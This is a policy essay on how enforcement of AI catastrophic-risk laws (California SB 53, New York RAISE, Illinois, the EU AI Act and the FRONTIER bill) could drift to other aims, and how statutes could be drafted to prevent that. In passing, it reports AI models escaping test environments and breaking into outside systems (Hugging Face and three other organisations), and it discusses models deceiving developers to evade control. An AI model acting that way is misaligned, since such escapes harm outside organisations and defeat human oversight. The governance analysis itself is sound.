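# Preventing mission creep in the enforcement of AI catastrophic-risk laws

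## The laws, the enforcement powers and what counts as mission creep

AI catastrophic-risk laws place duties on the companies building the most capable AI models, in order to prevent disasters such as a biological attack, a major cyberattack or an AI system escaping human control. California enacted the first such US state law in 2025. New York and Illinois have followed, the European Union has comparable rules in its broader AI Act, and a federal bill is pending in Congress. To enforce these laws, officials can collect confidential safety reports and sue for penalties. The federal bill would also let them order a company to stop using a model.

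Mission creep is the gradual or deliberate use of an enforcement power for purposes other than those the legislature intended. An attorney general might open a safety investigation and then use it to bargain over a chatbot's political opinions. Or a safety office might slowly become a general regulator of technology companies because its staff already have files on those companies.

### The laws and the powers they create

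The three state laws use the same key terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a kind the laws list.

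The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, served as the model. It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The company mostly writes its own rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, explains that the law leaves the design of safety practices to the companies because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check the results. The main duties took effect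 on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), and the first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due a year later.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill, but the amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, lists the remaining differences, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, against 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations. Illinois then added yearly audits by an independent third party, a first in US law according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Dunne (2026) reads the three statutes as a set that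 the states appear to have coordinated deliberately, each adding a layer. John Bailey, who compares them in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

The EU's rules cover smaller models and a wider range of harms. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society. An inquiry into discrimination by a widely used model could therefore fall within the purpose of the EU law but well outside that of the Californian law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU Act, finds that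 regulation is converging in outline but that definitions and scope still differ.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would preempt state laws on the same subject, replacing them with a federal system. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as laws to be preempted. It describes three tiers of developer, with licensed independent verification organisations continually assessing the top tier. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

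Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with four co-sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That timetable now looks doubtful. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the text and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

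| Law | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 | California Legislature |
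| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same thresholds as California | Framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure of owners | State attorney general; the new office can fine over disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Wiley |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Much the same duties, plus a yearly independent audit | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Enacted; disclosure duties start January 1, 2027, framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 | Latham & Watkins |
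| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Model evaluation; risk reduction; reports of serious incidents; cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Articles 51, 55 and 101 of the Act |
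| US FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations; higher tiers start at $1 billion and $10 billion of AI spending over three years, with revenue tests | Transparency and incident reports for all; framework and yearly audit for large developers; continuing outside assessment for the largest | Commerce Department; US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order | Pending in the House; lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027 | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |

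A first violation in any of the three states carries a penalty of at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. SB 53 doesn't let officials halt a model, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would. A bigger power makes a stronger threat, so officials are presumably more tempted to use it for other purposes. Even small penalties leave some temptation, because an investigation brings a company legal costs and bad publicity however it ends.

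### Three tests for mission creep

Companies accuse nearly every regulator of overreach, and sometimes they are right. A definition of mission creep is only useful if an outsider can apply it without taking either side's word. Three questions will usually settle whether mission creep has occurred. For what purpose did the legislature grant the power? What purpose does the power serve now? If the two differ, did the legislature authorise the change? If it did not, there is mission creep, and the power is a redirected power. The definition applies whether officials drifted there by small steps or intended the change from the start.

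The original purpose of SB 53 is fairly easy to find. The legislature names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in its opening findings, and it justifies incident reporting as a way to keep public authorities informed of risks to public safety. The findings also mention protecting consumers and advancing competition, and a lawyer could quote those lines to support an antitrust campaign. But the law's duties are a better guide to its purpose, and nearly all of them concern catastrophic risk. The legislature seems to have mentioned consumers and competition as benefits it expected from transparency in general.

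The present aim is harder to establish, because officials seldom announce a new one and the reason they state may be a pretext, a lawful reason that hides the real one. It helps to ask what the company would have to do to make the enforcement stop. If publishing the missing document or fixing the security flaw would be enough, the power is probably still serving its purpose. If dropping a lawsuit against the governor would be enough, the power is no longer serving its purpose. This is evidence of the aim, not proof, because settlements between regulators and companies often contain odd terms for innocent reasons.

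A legislature can authorise a change afterwards, by amending the law, or in advance, by giving officials some discretion to adjust it. The laws differ in how much discretion they give. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general revise the definitions of who is covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final version keeps that decision for the legislature, with recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official could raise the coverage thresholds by rule, which would release companies from the law but could not bring new ones under it. Using such discretion for the statute's purpose is not mission creep. Continued funding is a more doubtful case, in which a legislature knows that the use of a power has drifted but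 keeps paying for it. That should not count as authorisation, because no member has had to vote on the change itself.

### Conduct that resembles mission creep

Legislatures are free to widen their own laws, within constitutional limits. In September 2026 California's governor signed one bill on how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law and another creating a registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes the company's proposal to amend SB 53 so that developers must also monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI made the proposal after one of its own models escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. These changes could add up to much more regulation, but they are open legislative expansion and not mission creep, because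 elected members decide on them in public.

The Hugging Face incident also shows how a statute's wording can leave room for honest disagreement. SB 53 treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not when this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether a developer must report an escape from a test that injured nobody. An attorney general who argued for a duty to report might lose in court, but would still be pursuing the danger that the legislature had in mind. However, a long run of such readings, each a little wider than the last, is one way that gradual mission creep happens. The enforcer's aim therefore needs checking from time to time, even when no single reading looks unreasonable.

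Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the companies it is supposed to control, is different from mission creep. A captured regulator usually does too little, for example by accepting an empty safety framework. But an agency could be both captured and engaged in mission creep if it used a safety power against a small developer to protect a favoured large one.

An official may also claim a power that the statute never granted. If a California official cited SB 53 to order a company to withdraw a model, the order would be plainly unlawful, and a court could strike it down without examining the official's motives. Redirected powers are harder to catch because the official is usually allowed to take the action, such as opening an inquiry. Some redirected uses are also illegal, but only because of the official's reason for acting.

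Harsh enforcement is not in itself mission creep, though it is perhaps what companies are most likely to call mission creep. An attorney general who seeks the maximum penalty for every late incident report may be punishing companies disproportionately, but is still using the power for the reason the legislature granted it.

### The tests applied to four invented cases

Suppose a large developer in California never publishes a safety framework, and the attorney general sues for $1 million. Publishing a framework is the central duty under SB 53 and the suit aims to enforce it, so there is no mission creep, even if the company thinks the penalty is excessive. The answer could change if six companies had failed to publish and the attorney general sued only the one whose chief executive had funded a rival candidate. The second test would then need a much closer look.

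In another state, officials are investigating whether a developer hid a dangerous capability. They let the company know that they will drop the investigation if its chatbot stops giving certain answers about an election. The company agrees and the officials close the file. The legislature granted the power to prevent catastrophes, but the officials are using it to control political speech, and no statute allows the exchange. This is deliberate mission creep and also jawboning, meaning informal pressure backed by the threat of a legal power. Since nobody issued an order, there may be little for a court to review. Safety also suffers, because the investigation may have been justified and now nobody is looking into the capability.

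In the third case, a legislature passes a statute that adds child safety to the duties of frontier developers. The aim has changed, but the legislature changed it, so under the third test this is not mission creep. People may still think the statute unwise, perhaps because it will divert a small office from rarer and larger dangers. The statute also authorises only what its text covers. If it adds a duty to report on child safety, that does not by itself allow officials to use every older power, including any power to stop a model, for child safety.

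The case of the tax officials is harder. A developer files a confidential incident report, and the office that receives it passes a copy to the state tax agency, which uses the figures on computing equipment for an audit. A report meant to warn of danger is now being used to raise revenue. In California, whether the legislature authorised this depends on the meaning of "appropriate". SB 53 permits the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to "appropriate state agencies" without defining the term. On a broad reading, any agency with a lawful interest qualifies. On a narrower one, the agency must be able to do something about the danger. The narrower reading fits better with the law's findings on public safety and its instruction to weigh trade secrets and security before sending a report anywhere. On that reading the transfer is mission creep, though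 probably of the gradual kind, by officials who thought they were being helpful. Sending the report to the tax agency would be proper if the incident had been a model's intrusion into that agency's own computers.

### Two opposed worries

Some critics fear that officials will use safety powers for censorship or favouritism. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that much of what people do with AI is expression protected by the First Amendment. It says that unless a statute confines officials to the riskiest uses, any administration could cite safety to punish a company whose model it considers "too woke", biased or a source of misinformation. Cato points to export controls that the Trump administration imposed on a leading AI company in 2026 with little justification. It also cites a statement by Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, that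 the government would probably use such controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The same powers would allow favouritism, since an official who can hold back one company's model can leave a competitor's alone.

Cato's examples concern federal powers that do not come from any catastrophic-risk statute. Cato complains that the executive need not meet set criteria, publish reasons or face an appeal, and a well-drafted statute could require all three. Trahan has promoted the FRONTIER Act on this ground. *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (Whitford, 2026) quotes a description of existing federal governance as "ad hoc, opaque and blunt". Abuse would still be a worry under a statute, which may give officials a respectable instrument they lacked before and so make abuse easier to disguise.

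Others worry that fear of abuse will leave regulators too weak to stop a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is less speculative than it was when California's legislature debated SB 53. Besides the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and into the systems of three outside organisations, as Engadget also reported. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. The Institute for Law & AI, answering critics of the earlier, stricter version of the RAISE Act, warned that if such laws fail, the likely result is worse law or none, and that either would be very bad when the aim is to prevent mass casualties.

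The legislative record gives this second worry some support. California's governor vetoed a predecessor to SB 53 that would have required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53's maximum penalty then fell from $10 million to $1 million as the bill moved through the legislature, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In New York, the Future of Privacy Forum reported top penalties of $10 million and $30 million in the bill awaiting signature, but the final law set them at $1 million and $3 million. The objections that the Forum reports from California were mainly about cost, technical feasibility and innovation, so fear of official abuse does not seem to be the main reason these laws have been weakened so far. That could change if legislators respond to that fear by shrinking powers instead of tying them more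 tightly to their purpose.

The first worry currently best fits the federal executive, which already acts against AI companies without a dedicated statute. The second fits the states, whose penalties are small compared with the revenues of the companies they regulate. A law can address both worries by granting a strong power with only one permitted use. But the two conflict when a safeguard slows enforcement or narrows what it covers. For example, requiring a hearing before an order delays the order, and a closed list of dangers omits any that its drafters didn't foresee.

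## Finding where a statute could be turned to other aims

A careful reader can find many of a safety law's weak points before anyone misuses them. Political scientists and lawyers have studied why powers drift in fields such as air pollution, forestry and electricity, and their explanations suggest what to look for in a law's text.

### Why powers drift

A legislature that notices drift often fails to pass a correction. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explain why in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). They treat a statute as a bargain between politicians who wanted different things. When an agency departs from the bargain, its new policy becomes the starting point for any further negotiation, and one of the original parties may prefer the new policy and block a correction.

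The problem appears in a simplified version of their model, which uses invented numbers and, like the original, ignores veto overrides. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how widely an attorney general uses an AI safety law. The assembly would like a 2, the senate a 5 and the governor an 8, and they settle on 5. If the attorney general drifts to 7, the governor prefers that to 5 and will veto any bill to go back. If the attorney general goes to 10, the governor also wants a correction, but will sign only a bill that lands closer to 8 than 10 does, which means somewhere above 6. The law doesn't return to 5 in either case, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A legislature's silence is therefore poor evidence of approval, because both chambers object to the drift to 7 but can't reverse it.

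McCubbins and colleagues' main historical example is the Clean Air Act of 1970. Courts decided that it required regulators to keep clean areas from getting significantly dirtier, and McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress could not restore its original choice or change the courts' policy much. In 1977 Congress instead rewrote the agency's procedures and required a fuller written record for the agency's rules. This is a single case that they chose to illustrate their theory, and judges rather than officials started the drift.

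On this account, politicians do better to constrain an agency in advance. If they know exactly what they want, they can write it into the law. If the subject is too technical or changes too fast, they can make the agency announce its plans and hear objections before it acts, so that they learn of a deviation in time to stop it. They can also rely on "fire alarms", meaning complaints from the people a law should benefit. AI catastrophe laws have few of these because they benefit everyone, so nobody in particular has much reason to watch the agency. The regulated companies do watch, but a company that has made a concession to get an investigation closed will probably keep quiet about it.

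None of this means that agencies are out of control. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran use the Federal Trade Commission to dispute the theory that regulators pursue their own goals with little oversight from Congress. Oversight hearings may be rare because Congress neglects the agency, but they may also be rare because officials already know what Congress would punish and avoid it.

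Enforcement can drift even when officials share the legislature's goals. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) predicts that agencies with several goals will neglect any goal that is hard to measure and interferes with goals that are easier to measure. Legislators can reward only what they can see, so even a loyal agency has a reason to produce visible results. Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which some observers accused of putting timber production ahead of its other duties. An attorney general's office could have the same incentive, because it can count consumer refunds but not disasters that never happened.

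Stored information can also acquire new uses. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as a change that transforms a data-processing system's proper function without people noticing, and that is open to dispute for that reason. Each new use looks like a small extension of the last, but eventually the system is doing a different job without anyone having debated whether it should. According to a critique from the AI Now Institute, definitions like this one make creep sound like an exception, when openness to new uses is a core feature of such systems. For an office that holds confidential safety reports, it is safer to assume the critique is right.

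### The case for letting powers stretch

Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, make the best case for flexibility. They argue that Congress has become so polarised that it seldom updates old laws, and that the public loses benefits if agencies don't adapt those laws to new problems. They studied two agencies that did so. The Environmental Protection Agency applied the Clean Air Act to greenhouse gases, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission used a 1935 law to modernise electricity markets. Both agencies consulted widely and in public, and both claimed less power than they could have, trimming their plans with courts and congressional committees in mind.

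One episode in the electricity case is less reassuring. The commission wanted utilities to hand control of their transmission lines to independent regional bodies but had no authority to require this, so it made other benefits, including its approval of mergers, conditional on joining. This need not count as mission creep, because the commission was arguably still pursuing the law's purpose of fair wholesale prices. But an official with a worse purpose could use the same technique.

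Congress has sometimes passed a new law after officials put an old one to a new use. Michael Herz, reviewing Freeman and Spence's article for Jotwell, recalls an 1899 law against obstructing navigable waters, which President Nixon turned into a permit system for water pollution in 1970. Congress replaced that system with the Clean Water Act two years later. Freeman and Spence argue that Congress no longer responds this way. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy draws the opposite lesson from the same delays. When decades pass between the grant of a power and its use, officials may use it for purposes that the enacting Congress never considered, and to which it may be poorly suited.

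The argument for flexibility in AI laws is stronger for which models they cover than for which harms they aim to prevent. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little training computation to reach the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold can therefore go out of date within months. The list of harms changes more slowly. States have also had little trouble so far passing and amending AI laws, so a Californian agency has less reason than a federal one to cite legislative gridlock as grounds for flexibility.

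### What is different about catastrophic risk

An office that prevents rare events has little to show for its work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without a safety office and 0.5% with one. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is then about 90% without the office and 95% with it, so the legislature can learn almost nothing about whether the office is working from a decade without one. The staff still have to defend a budget, which gives them reason to look for problems where their work would have more visible results. The escapes from test environments in 2026 weaken this argument somewhat, because near misses give a safety office real incidents to investigate.

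Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Leverage over each one is valuable because an official who wants to change what chatbots tell people about an election, or where a company builds its next data centre, needs to persuade only a few executives.

Uncertainty about the risks also makes a pretext hard to disprove. Experts disagree about how to measure the dangers of frontier models and when those dangers will arise, so an official who claims to fear a particular model can nearly always find some support. Henry Farrell, in *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* (2026), describes a similar difficulty with export controls, which depend on difficult judgments about how an adversary might use a technology. Farrell also explains how vagueness adds to an official's power. American financial sanctions were so unclear that banks avoided any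 doubtful business, including some that may have been legal.

The high thresholds in these laws also make drift less likely. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to fight an improper demand in court, while a small one might have to give in. Legislators and journalists can follow a handful of companies more easily than thousands. The thresholds also keep officials away from most of the industry, although this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper and more models pass 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that broader coverage could divert regulators from the worst risks. SB 53's revenue test limits this problem for its heavier duties but not for its lighter ones, such as incident reporting.

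A developer that is able to sue the state may still choose not to. A lawsuit can easily cost more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation, and a quiet concession may cost less than either. Large developers can probably resist open overreach, but they are less of a safeguard against private bargains, which suit both sides.

### The dispute over SB 1047's regulator

Californians argued about several of these problems in 2024 while debating SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor to SB 53. Early drafts would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Government Operations Agency. The division would have issued guidance, received certifications from developers and promoted oversight of models (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Developers could have claimed an exemption for a model that was not capable of massive harm, but they would have had to send the division their reasoning,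 according to the online essay *Thoughts on SB 1047*.

The policy writer Dean Ball argued in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024) that the political system would eventually abuse any regulation of AI models, as opposed to regulation of what people do with them. Ball objected to the political and economic pressures on the regulator, which better drafting would not remove. Ball thought a regulator of models would almost certainly end up blocking or hindering many beneficial uses of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* reports a related warning from Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen that regulators look for things to regulate and take on many other tasks over time.

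Biber's theory gives this warning some support. An office whose successes are invisible has a reason to find other work, and a permanent staff of AI specialists would have the skills to do it. But Ball was making a forecast and his example was hypothetical, and the two agencies Freeman and Spence studied were more restrained than his argument would predict.

Mowshowitz, who defended the bill, described it in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* as a law for the companies behind the world's largest and most advanced models. Its supporters also answered the objection by amending the bill, which, according to Mowshowitz's guide, removed the Frontier Model Division. In the amended version, a nine-member board appointed by the governor and the two legislative chambers would write rules for audits and issue nonbinding guidance for developers. The board could still have adjusted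 the computing threshold.

One commenter on the guide was not satisfied, and could not see what in the amended bill would stop the state from using it for purposes other than preventing catastrophic harm. The commenter imagined Governor Gavin Newsom seeing an offensive image online and calling the attorney general to demand the shutdown of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, only to be told that the bill deals solely with catastrophic harm. This worry differs from Ball's, and removing a regulator does not address it, because an attorney general with a valid safety case against a company can still use that case to bargain over other matters.

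SB 53 has neither the division nor the board. It also drops three features of SB 1047 that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists among the main targets of criticism: new liability for harm, a requirement to build in a shutdown capability, and rules making cloud computing companies check their customers' identities. Existing offices handle the remaining work, and none of them works only on frontier AI. Ball's argument now applies better to New York, where a new office will have its own power to write regulations.

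### Six routes to check

The table below lists six ways officials could turn a safety power to another aim and how to spot each one in a statute's text. It then assesses California's SB 53 against each, using the enacted text. If the law leaves one of these ways open, that is a weakness in the law, not evidence that anyone has exploited it.

| Route | Sign that it is open | SB 53 | Provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
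| Stretched definition: officials read a term to cover harms outside the law's purpose | Open-ended lists, undefined terms, no minimum scale of harm, or an agency's power to redefine terms | Partly open | § 22757.11(c), (d) and (g); § 22757.14; Sec. 5(b) |
| Traded threat: officials drop a case in return for an unrelated concession | Free choice over whether to sue and settle, with no duty to give reasons or publish terms | Open | § 22757.15 |
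| Reused information: another office uses safety reports for its own aims | Permission to share reports with no limit on what the recipient does with them | Open | § 22757.13(b)(2), (e) and (f) |
| Borrowed violation: another statute treats a breach of this one as a breach of its own | No clause making the law's own remedies exclusive | Open | § 22757.15(b); Sec. 5(c) |
| Neighbouring power: officials use a different power with looser limits on the same company | A clause preserving all other powers, with no condition on their use | Partly open | Sec. 5(c) and (f) |
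| Extra duties: the enforcing agency acquires unrelated work | A vague mission, or unrelated programmes in the same agency's hands | Closed | § 22757.13(d) and (h); Government Code § 11546.8 |

The definition of catastrophic risk is hard to stretch. Besides a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, it requires a model to have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, to have committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or to have evaded the control of its developer or user. No agency can add to this list or change who is covered.

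SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is looser. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes a single death or injury, and the act does not define "loss of control". If a user died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it against its developer's instructions, a lawyer could argue that the chatbot was out of control and that the developer broke the law by failing to report the death. Such a case would have little to do with bioweapons, and a court might well reject the argument. But the legislature told courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help the lawyer.

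Officials could also use a developer's own safety framework for other aims, since the attorney general can penalise a large developer for breaking it. They could press a company to add a promise about, say, political content, and then threaten to enforce it. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so the threat should fail in court. A sentence in the statute limiting enforcement to those protocols would remove the doubt.

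SB 53 is easier to misuse through traded threats, in which the attorney general offers not to seek penalties in exchange for an unrelated concession. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties, which stops several prosecutors from making rival demands but leaves all the bargaining to one office. The act does not require the attorney general to explain why a case was opened or closed, and it does not limit what a settlement may contain. The $1 million cap keeps the threat fairly small, but it applies to each violation, and the act does not specify how to count violations. If every misleading statement counts separately, the total could be far higher.

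The sharing clause could allow information to be reused for other aims. It lets state officials send reports to "appropriate state agencies" and also to the governor and the federal government, which do not have to be "appropriate." A federal department in a dispute with a company could therefore receive that company's incident reports. State officials can share whistleblowers' reports in the same way. They must first weigh trade secrets and security, but they do not have to ask why the recipient wants the report. The exemption from California's public records law keeps the reports from journalists and competitors, but it does not restrict sharing with other officials.

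Summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models have better protection. The sharing clause does not mention them, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. But the act does not require that need to concern catastrophic risk.

The least obvious weakness is that a violation of one statute can be enforced through another. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any unlawful business practice, so a breach of another statute can also breach that law. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue under it. SB 53 reserves to the attorney general only the penalties "described in this section", and its closing provisions preserve remedies under existing law. A district attorney could argue that a penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is a separate remedy. The developer would answer that the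 legislature wanted a single enforcer. A clause making SB 53's remedies exclusive would settle the matter, but it would also stop courts from using the Unfair Competition Law to order a company to comply with these duties, for which SB 53 itself provides only money penalties.

SB 53 overrides rules that cities and counties adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. But it leaves the attorney general's consumer protection and antitrust powers untouched, and no state law could limit federal powers. In 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls on an Anthropic model without needing an AI safety statute. A determined official who faces strict limits in a safety law may therefore use another law instead, so a reviewer should list every power that official holds over the same companies.

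The legislature kept unrelated work away from SB 53's enforcers, so they have no extra duties that could turn enforcement to other aims. The act also plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI, a mission vague enough to justify almost anything. But a separate consortium plans the cluster, does so only if the legislature funds the work, and dissolves after it reports. The Office of Emergency Services can write regulations under the act only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of California's.

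This separation is sensible. Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) finds that US federal agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they more often have to take conflicting stances towards the same targets. An office that had to both promote and police AI companies would face that conflict. But the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general already had large workloads with more visible results before SB 53, and if Biber is right, they are more likely to neglect AI catastrophes than to use them to expand their own power. For example, the Office of Emergency Services may be slow to read a report about a misbehaving model during a bad wildfire season.

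## Writing a definition of catastrophic harm that does not stretch

An official who wants to use a safety law against ordinary harms must first argue that those harms are catastrophic. In California that is difficult because a risk must satisfy every part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, though some parts are much stronger safeguards than others.

### The parts of California's definition

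The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier developer's work on its models will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also come from one incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
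- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

"Foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched scenarios but little else. SB 53 defines neither word, and an official who wants to call a risk foreseeable can usually find an expert who has predicted it. "Materially contribute" excludes cases where the model played a trivial part, such as correcting the spelling in a bomb threat, but it doesn't require the model to be the main cause.

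The numerical thresholds exclude harms such as a single death or an emptied bank account. But they cover disasters that might happen, so an official only has to argue that some flaw could one day produce 51 victims. Any law meant to prevent disasters will have this weakness, so the rest of the definition also has to limit what counts as catastrophic.

The definition also has a small gap in its wording. It refers to "serious injury", while the incident-reporting rules refer to "bodily injury" and, in one place, "serious physical injury". A lawyer could argue that the legislature left out "physical" on purpose, so severe psychological harm counts towards the 50. Adding "physical" to the definition would close the gap.

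The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a chatbot worsened the depression of thousands of users over a year, the total harm might be terrible, but no single incident would meet the threshold. An official could argue that releasing the faulty model was the single incident. That argument is weak, and even if it were accepted, the harm would not qualify unless the model had also done something on the list.

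The list of causes limits the definition most, because it excludes whole subjects, including bias, privacy, misinformation and lost jobs, however many people they affect. The vaguest cause on the list is evading control, which SB 53 does not define. A chatbot that swears after its developer told it not to has in some sense evaded control, but the casualty threshold helps exclude cases like this, which fall far short of 50 deaths.

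Four exclusions then remove particular cases:

- Information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model does not count, so the state can't penalise a developer because its model repeats a chemistry textbook.
- Lawful activity of the federal government does not count, which keeps a state official from using the law to fight a military contract.
- Harm from a model combined with other software does not count unless the model materially contributed to it.
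- A fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property.

SB 53 contains two definitions of catastrophic risk. The one for whistleblowers applies to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, including models below the computing threshold. This is sensible for protecting employees, who may not know how much computation a model used. But an official could quote the wider definition in a dispute governed by the narrower one. Drafters who need both definitions should use a different term for each.

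### New York, Congress and Anthropic

The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost identical to California's, but the differences in the surrounding text mostly make New York's harder to stretch. New York's act doesn't include California's instruction that courts interpret SB 53 liberally. However, it also omits the examples of dangers in California's findings, which are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, so a New York judge would have slightly less evidence of the law's purpose.

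The federal FRONTIER Act widens the same definition. The July 2026 text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. It also covers help with a weapon that is not expert-level, as long as that help is unavailable to the public. The bill does not define "cyber weapon", and security researchers write software every day that could serve as one.

The bill also changes the test for whether a developer has done enough, by requiring outside verifiers to check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An official who oversees those verifiers could object that a disfavoured chatbot has few benefits, which would shift the argument from the chatbot's danger to its worth. It is reasonable to accept more risk from a model that helps to cure diseases than from one that writes jokes, but a drafter who wants that comparison should list which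 benefits count.

Anthropic (2026) offers a different list in its *Advanced AI Framework*, its proposal for a federal law. The law would require developers to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic would be subject to this law, so it has an interest in a short list, although its proposed computing threshold is a tenth of California's.

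Anthropic's obligations "prioritize" the four risks, which would still let a regulator pursue a fifth. A legislature that wants a closed list should write "are limited to". Anthropic is right to tie automated research to the other three risks, because it is a step towards a disaster rather than a disaster in itself. Without that tie, a regulator could claim an interest in nearly everything an AI company does, because these companies now use their models for much of their own research.

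| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | "Significant" death, injury or damage, in line with SB 53 | None |
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | Same, plus help with cyber weapons | Biological weapons; cyber operations; loss of control; automated research that speeds these up | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
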